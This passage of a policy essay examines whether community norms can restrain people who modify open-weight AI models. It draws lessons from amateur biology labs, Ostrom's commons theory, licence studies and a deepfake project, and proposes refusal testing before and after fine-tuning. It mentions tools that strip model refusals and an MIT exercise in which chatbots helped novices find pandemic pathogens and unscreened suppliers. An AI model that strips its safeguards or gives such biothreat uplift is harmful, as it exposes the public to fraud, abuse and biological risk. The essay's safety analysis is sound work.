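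The same essay argues that the barriers of skill, equipment and screening are all weakening. It estimates that a working home laboratory would cost about $16,000. Benchtop machines can now make short stretches of DNA without an order to a supplier, and at least one manufacturer claims its machine can make whole genes. An American framework for screening DNA orders was due to take effect in 2025, but an executive order paused it that May. The order called for a replacement within 90 days, but none appeared by the deadline.

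AI could weaken the skill barrier in particular. In an exercise at MIT, students with no scientific training used chatbots to identify, within an hour, four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and companies unlikely to screen orders. Growing a virus is much harder than identifying one and finding a supplier, so the exercise is stronger evidence about access to knowledge than about laboratory skill. But if AI systems can coach a beginner through failed experiments, the skill barrier, which is the explanation that best fits the movement's good record, will become a less reliable safeguard, and the movement will have to depend more on its norms.

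Some of the newest self-experimenters have little contact with those norms. They buy unapproved peptides (short chains of amino acids) sold as research chemicals, mix them at home, and inject them on the advice of internet forums. They do not need a laboratory, so no laboratory director reviews their plans. The Food and Drug Administration sent more than 50 warning letters to sellers and compounders in 2024 and 2025.

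Officials still have trouble telling a hobbyist from a threat. The illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, was part of a COVID-test fraud case and had nothing to do with community biology. Its operator was awaiting sentence in August 2026, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). In July 2026, FBI agents and hazardous-materials crews went to the home of an 18-year-old graduate doing independent cancer research in Irvine, the second visit by the authorities that year. The family's lawyer called it a misunderstanding over legal chemicals, according to Silva (2026), *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid*. The director of a community laboratory might have settled the matter by calling an agent they already knew.

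## Norms in open-model communities, and whether the biology example carries over

Amateur biologists restrained one another mainly in shared laboratories, where a director could turn down a project. People who modify open-weight models mostly work at home, so they would have to rely more on community norms, which are rules of conduct that a group's members uphold themselves, without state enforcement. One example is crediting the model you started from. Someone who breaks a norm risks losing other members' respect or help.

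Norms last longest in groups whose members know one another, can see what the others do and can punish misconduct. A shared reputation that one member could ruin for the rest also helps. In laboratory games about sharing a limited resource, strangers who can't communicate tend to take too much, while groups that talk and agree on their own penalties do much better.

### Ostrom's conditions

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people will ruin any resource they hold in common. The political economist Elinor Ostrom later won the Nobel prize in economics for showing that they often don't. Farmers, fishers and villagers have run irrigation systems, fisheries and forests for themselves, in some cases for centuries. The arrangements that lasted tended to meet eight conditions, which Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, restates for AI:

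1. It is clear what the resource is and who may use it.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit also contribute.
3. Most people who have to follow the rules can help to change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves, or answer to the users.
5. Penalties are graduated, according to how serious the offence is.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government accepts the group's right to make its own rules.
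8. Large systems have several layers of organisation.

Garrido-Merchán argues that these conditions are relevant even though copying a model doesn't use it up. People still have to store models, document them and track their origins, and others can benefit from this work without doing any of it. For safety, the more important shared resource is probably public tolerance. One notorious derivative could lead to restrictions on everyone who publishes models, including people who adapt them to minority languages.

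Open-model communities meet some of the conditions. Anyone can download a public model and test it, which is easier than inspecting an experiment in somebody's garage. Hubs can impose graduated penalties, from a warning label to closing an account. But Hugging Face's users don't write its rules, and almost anyone can join. Many people also take part only briefly, which makes it hard to teach them the rules. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. In the discussions they sampled, the 5,647 users posted a median of one comment each, though some were surely more active elsewhere on the forum.

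A more basic difficulty is that the harm mostly falls on outsiders. People who overfish a lake eventually go hungry along with their neighbours, so they have a reason to agree on limits. But a woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake, or a pensioner who loses money to a scam, usually has no say in how others modify models. Those who modify models may face consequences only if they get bad press or a platform bans them.

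### Documentation, labels and licences

Model builders already have some documentation norms but follow them unevenly. Laufer and colleagues found that 67 per cent of models on Hugging Face had a model card, and that the median card was about 238 words long. Research cited in *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that only 7.1 per cent of models declare their training datasets in the fields the site provides, and most don't name a parent model.

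People seem more likely to label their work when the label benefits them. People who strip a model's refusals often put "uncensored" or "abliterated" in its name, which helps users find it. Some deepfake artists label their videos as fake because they want credit for their skill. Listing a model's training data, by contrast, takes work and probably attracts few extra downloads.

Some developers try to give norms legal force through responsible-use licences, which let anyone use a model except for listed purposes such as harassment, malware or disinformation. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Of the almost 650,000 that had a licence, about 12.1 per cent used one with such restrictions and 61.5 per cent used a standard open-source licence. The paper describes adoption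 as growing, but an earlier study it cites put the share above 20 per cent. The number of restricted models could still have risen while their share fell, and the two studies may also have classified licences differently.

Developers also change their minds about use restrictions. DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Stable Diffusion's developer dropped its restrictions and later brought them back.

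Nobody knows how often people use models for purposes their licences forbid. McDuff and colleagues say that tools for detecting this are "severely lacking", and that the clauses remain untested in court. It is easier to measure whether people pass the terms on. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into 136,375 software projects. Where a model had an AI-specific licence with use restrictions, only 0.4 per cent of the projects had a licence of that kind. Across all licences, 35.5 per cent of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

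These figures probably overstate the number of real breaches. A program can have its own permissive licence as long as its developer also passes on the model's terms. The researchers looked for those terms only in licence and notice files, so they could have missed terms placed elsewhere. Their software could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4 per cent of the conflicts it found in applications, so most of these developers could have avoided the conflict by choosing another licence. This suggests inattention more than defiance. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that hubs display the licences of a model's ancestors and warn uploaders about conflicts. That would help inattentive people, but a model developer who needs certainty would still have to use contracts or gated downloads.

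### The norm of obeying the user

Use restrictions conflict with an older norm of the free software movement, the right to run a program for any purpose, which it calls "Freedom 0". According to Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022), the Free Software Foundation opposes even a licence term against torture, because it thinks nobody could enforce it. The foundation also argues that if developers each added their own bans, such as one on use in war and another on use in meat production, people would find it practically impossible to comply with every licence and would turn to proprietary software. The Open Source Initiative acknowledges that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

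Some people who run open-weight models take the same principle to mean that a model should do what its user asks. Lee and colleagues found that members of r/LocalLLaMA wanted privacy, reliability and a chance to experiment, and also wanted to bypass "prescriptive censorship". Someone who holds this view will see removing refusals as a service to other users, so a norm against removing them would have to replace one that many members already hold.

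### A deepfake project that made its own rules

*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on how a group like this tries to restrain itself. It draws on interviews with eleven people involved in an open-source program for making deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another's body. The project's leaders had published a statement against unethical uses, including non-consensual pornography. They banned people who asked for help with such videos, and under their chat server's rules, even discussing pornography was grounds for an immediate ban.

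The leaders didn't think they could do much more. They had released the program under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and share it, and one contributor said "There is no takesies-backsies." The leaders had discussed adding a filter for pornographic images, but concluded that users would remove it from the code. They also feared that people would move to a "fork", a separate copy of the project whose leaders might have no rules at all. One participant thought a filter would still stop many people, because those who want this kind of pornography usually have little interest in how the software works. The popularity of stripped models that are easy to install supports that view.

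So the leaders withheld their own help. This is compatible with Freedom 0, because a volunteer can let everyone use a program without teaching them how. But it only affects people who need help and are honest about why. One leader sometimes learned about pornographic uses from the program's crash reports, but tried not to read those details because the reports were useful for fixing bugs, and improving the software mattered more to the leader than the norm did.

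Outside pressure also mattered. Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had put it behind a login page, and Discord had banned some members. One leader said the public statements were a response to these restrictions. The leader also adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub had required before it would remove the login page. The leaders thought the restrictions were unfair, because a rival project linked directly to a pornography site and had apparently not faced them. If platforms punish projects inconsistently, a group has less reason to protect its reputation.

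Widder and colleagues did not measure whether the rules reduced the number of abusive videos, and they chose this project because its leaders were unusually willing to discuss ethics. The study is therefore good evidence of how such norms work, but not of how much harm they prevent.

Visibility helps explain which harms a community can control. Widder and colleagues distinguish harm caused by a flaw in software from harm caused by how somebody uses it. Open-source developers can find a flaw in public code and trace it to whoever wrote it, but they can't see what users do with the software. Similarly, other people can find and repair a medical fine-tune that has lost its refusals, but they will probably never learn that someone used a chatbot without refusals for blackmail.

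### What carries over from biology

Community laboratories had premises, so their directors could decide who came in and what those people worked on. Some model work also depends on other people's equipment. For example, GLM-5.3 is too large for an ordinary computer, so a company that rents out powerful machines could set conditions for modifying it. But a hobbyist with a gaming computer can fine-tune a small model without asking anyone.

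Biologists also need materials that run out, and suppliers can screen each order. Someone who modifies models needs to download a base model only once and can then alter it any number of times. The base model's developer or the hub could screen that download, but anyone who passes can give copies to people who would fail the screening.

Another restraint that doesn't carry over is danger to oneself, which gave even a selfish biologist a reason to be careful. A volunteer whose medical model recommends the wrong dose is in no danger and may never hear about the patient. The mistake can also spread more easily, because copying the model takes almost no effort.

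Anonymity weakens penalties, because a modifier can publish under a nickname and open another account after a ban. But a nickname can still carry a reputation, so a large redistributor with years of uploads and thousands of followers has more to lose than someone who opened an account yesterday.

Moral disagreement may be the most important difference from biology. The groups that wrote the biology codes argued about regulation but agreed that people should use biotechnology peacefully, whereas modifiers don't agree that removing refusals is wrong. They might find it easier to agree on honest labels, on warning a clinic about a dosing error, or on not making sexual images of people without their consent. Many of the people Widder and colleagues interviewed cared strongly about consent, though at least one thought making such images privately was acceptable if nobody shared them.

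Lack of skill also limits people who modify open models less than it limited amateur biologists, because the tool Heretic can automatically remove a small model's refusals. Modifiers would therefore need stronger norms to match the biologists' safety record.

One advantage of software over laboratory work is that its makers can build a norm into the tools. Qiu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *From Collaboration to Regulation*, studied the written rules of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Paddle, three widely used sets of tools for building AI models. These projects have documented roles, instructions for contributors and standards for accepting code. Nobody has to approve a model before its maker uploads it, but maintainers review changes to tools like these. If the maintainers of a few popular fine-tuning programs agreed to include a safety test, it would reach many people who modify models but never read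 a code of ethics. However, Qiu and colleagues note that maintainers often write rules only after a problem has appeared.

### Four norms that people could check

A norm of testing safety before and after fine-tuning looks the most feasible. The modifier would publish how often the parent and the derivative refused the same requests. The hub or a sceptical user could repeat the test if both models are public. Some modifiers might train a model to do well on the published requests, so the hub should keep other test requests secret. The norm would not require anyone to preserve refusals, so even someone who objects to refusals on principle could follow it.

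People who modify a model could also declare its parent models and say whether anyone had deliberately removed its safeguards. The hub could check the parent models by comparing weights and the safeguards by running a refusal test. People who remove safeguards often advertise it already, so this would mainly help people who later fine-tune or merge those models without knowing their history. A standard label would make models with their safeguards removed slightly easier for a fraudster to find, but a search for "uncensored" already finds thousands.

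A norm of reporting dangerous derivatives privately would be harder to check. Security researchers often tell a company about a flaw before they publish it, and someone who finds a model that recommends lethal doses could tell its maker and the hub first, because a public warning can advertise the model. One person Widder and colleagues interviewed recalled that copies of a tool used by music pirates had spread widely after GitHub removed it. The hub could publish how many reports it received and how quickly it acted, and researchers could test it by reporting models they already knew to be dangerous. But nobody can count the people who noticed a problem and kept quiet. The norm would also need a narrow definition of "dangerous", because reports about every stripped model would make the urgent ones harder to spot.

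Finally, large redistributors could adopt rules for the requests they accept. They could refuse to compress models advertised for breaking into computers. For other models, they could first ask for a declared parent model and a refusal test. Three accounts made more than half of the compressed copies that 10a Labs counted, and the largest takes requests in public, so outsiders could compare the requests with the uploads. These redistributors come closer to meeting Ostrom's conditions than the community as a whole, because there are few of them, their work is visible and they have reputations to protect. Like the leaders of the deepfake project, they would only be refusing to do the work themselves.

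### When a norm reduces risk

The effect of a norm depends on how much of the risk comes from the people who follow it. Suppose they account for a share f of the total, and following the norm removes a share r of their part. The fraction of the risk that remains is

remaining risk = 1 − f × r

In the earlier example, 1,000 modifiers each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing something seriously harmful by mistake. If 900 of them start testing their models, and the tests catch nine in ten of their mistakes, f and r are both 0.9. The expected number of harmful releases falls from 1 to 0.19, and the chance of at least one falls from 63 per cent to about 17 per cent.

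But the 100 who ignore the norm may be the most careless. If they account for 90 per cent of the risk, f is 0.1. The expected number of harmful releases then falls to 0.91, and the chance of at least one falls only from 63 to 60 per cent. In both cases 90 per cent of modifiers follow the norm, so high compliance alone does not show that the norm works.

The more hopeful case seems closer to the truth for accidental losses of safety. Many people who modify models probably don't know that harmless training data can weaken refusals, and the avoidable licence conflicts suggest that carelessness is common. People who weaken safety by accident have little reason to resist a test that reveals the problem, especially if their software runs it for them.

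For deliberate stripping, f is likely to be small, and a single release can be enough. Suppose 20 people each intend to strip and publish a powerful new model, and a norm gives each of them an independent 90 per cent chance of changing their mind. On average, two will go ahead. But the chance that at least one does is about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰), and one published copy can supply everyone who wants it. If an equally effective norm led to fixes for 18 of 20 unsafe medical models, each used by a different clinic, patients at those 18 clinics would be safer whatever the other two did.
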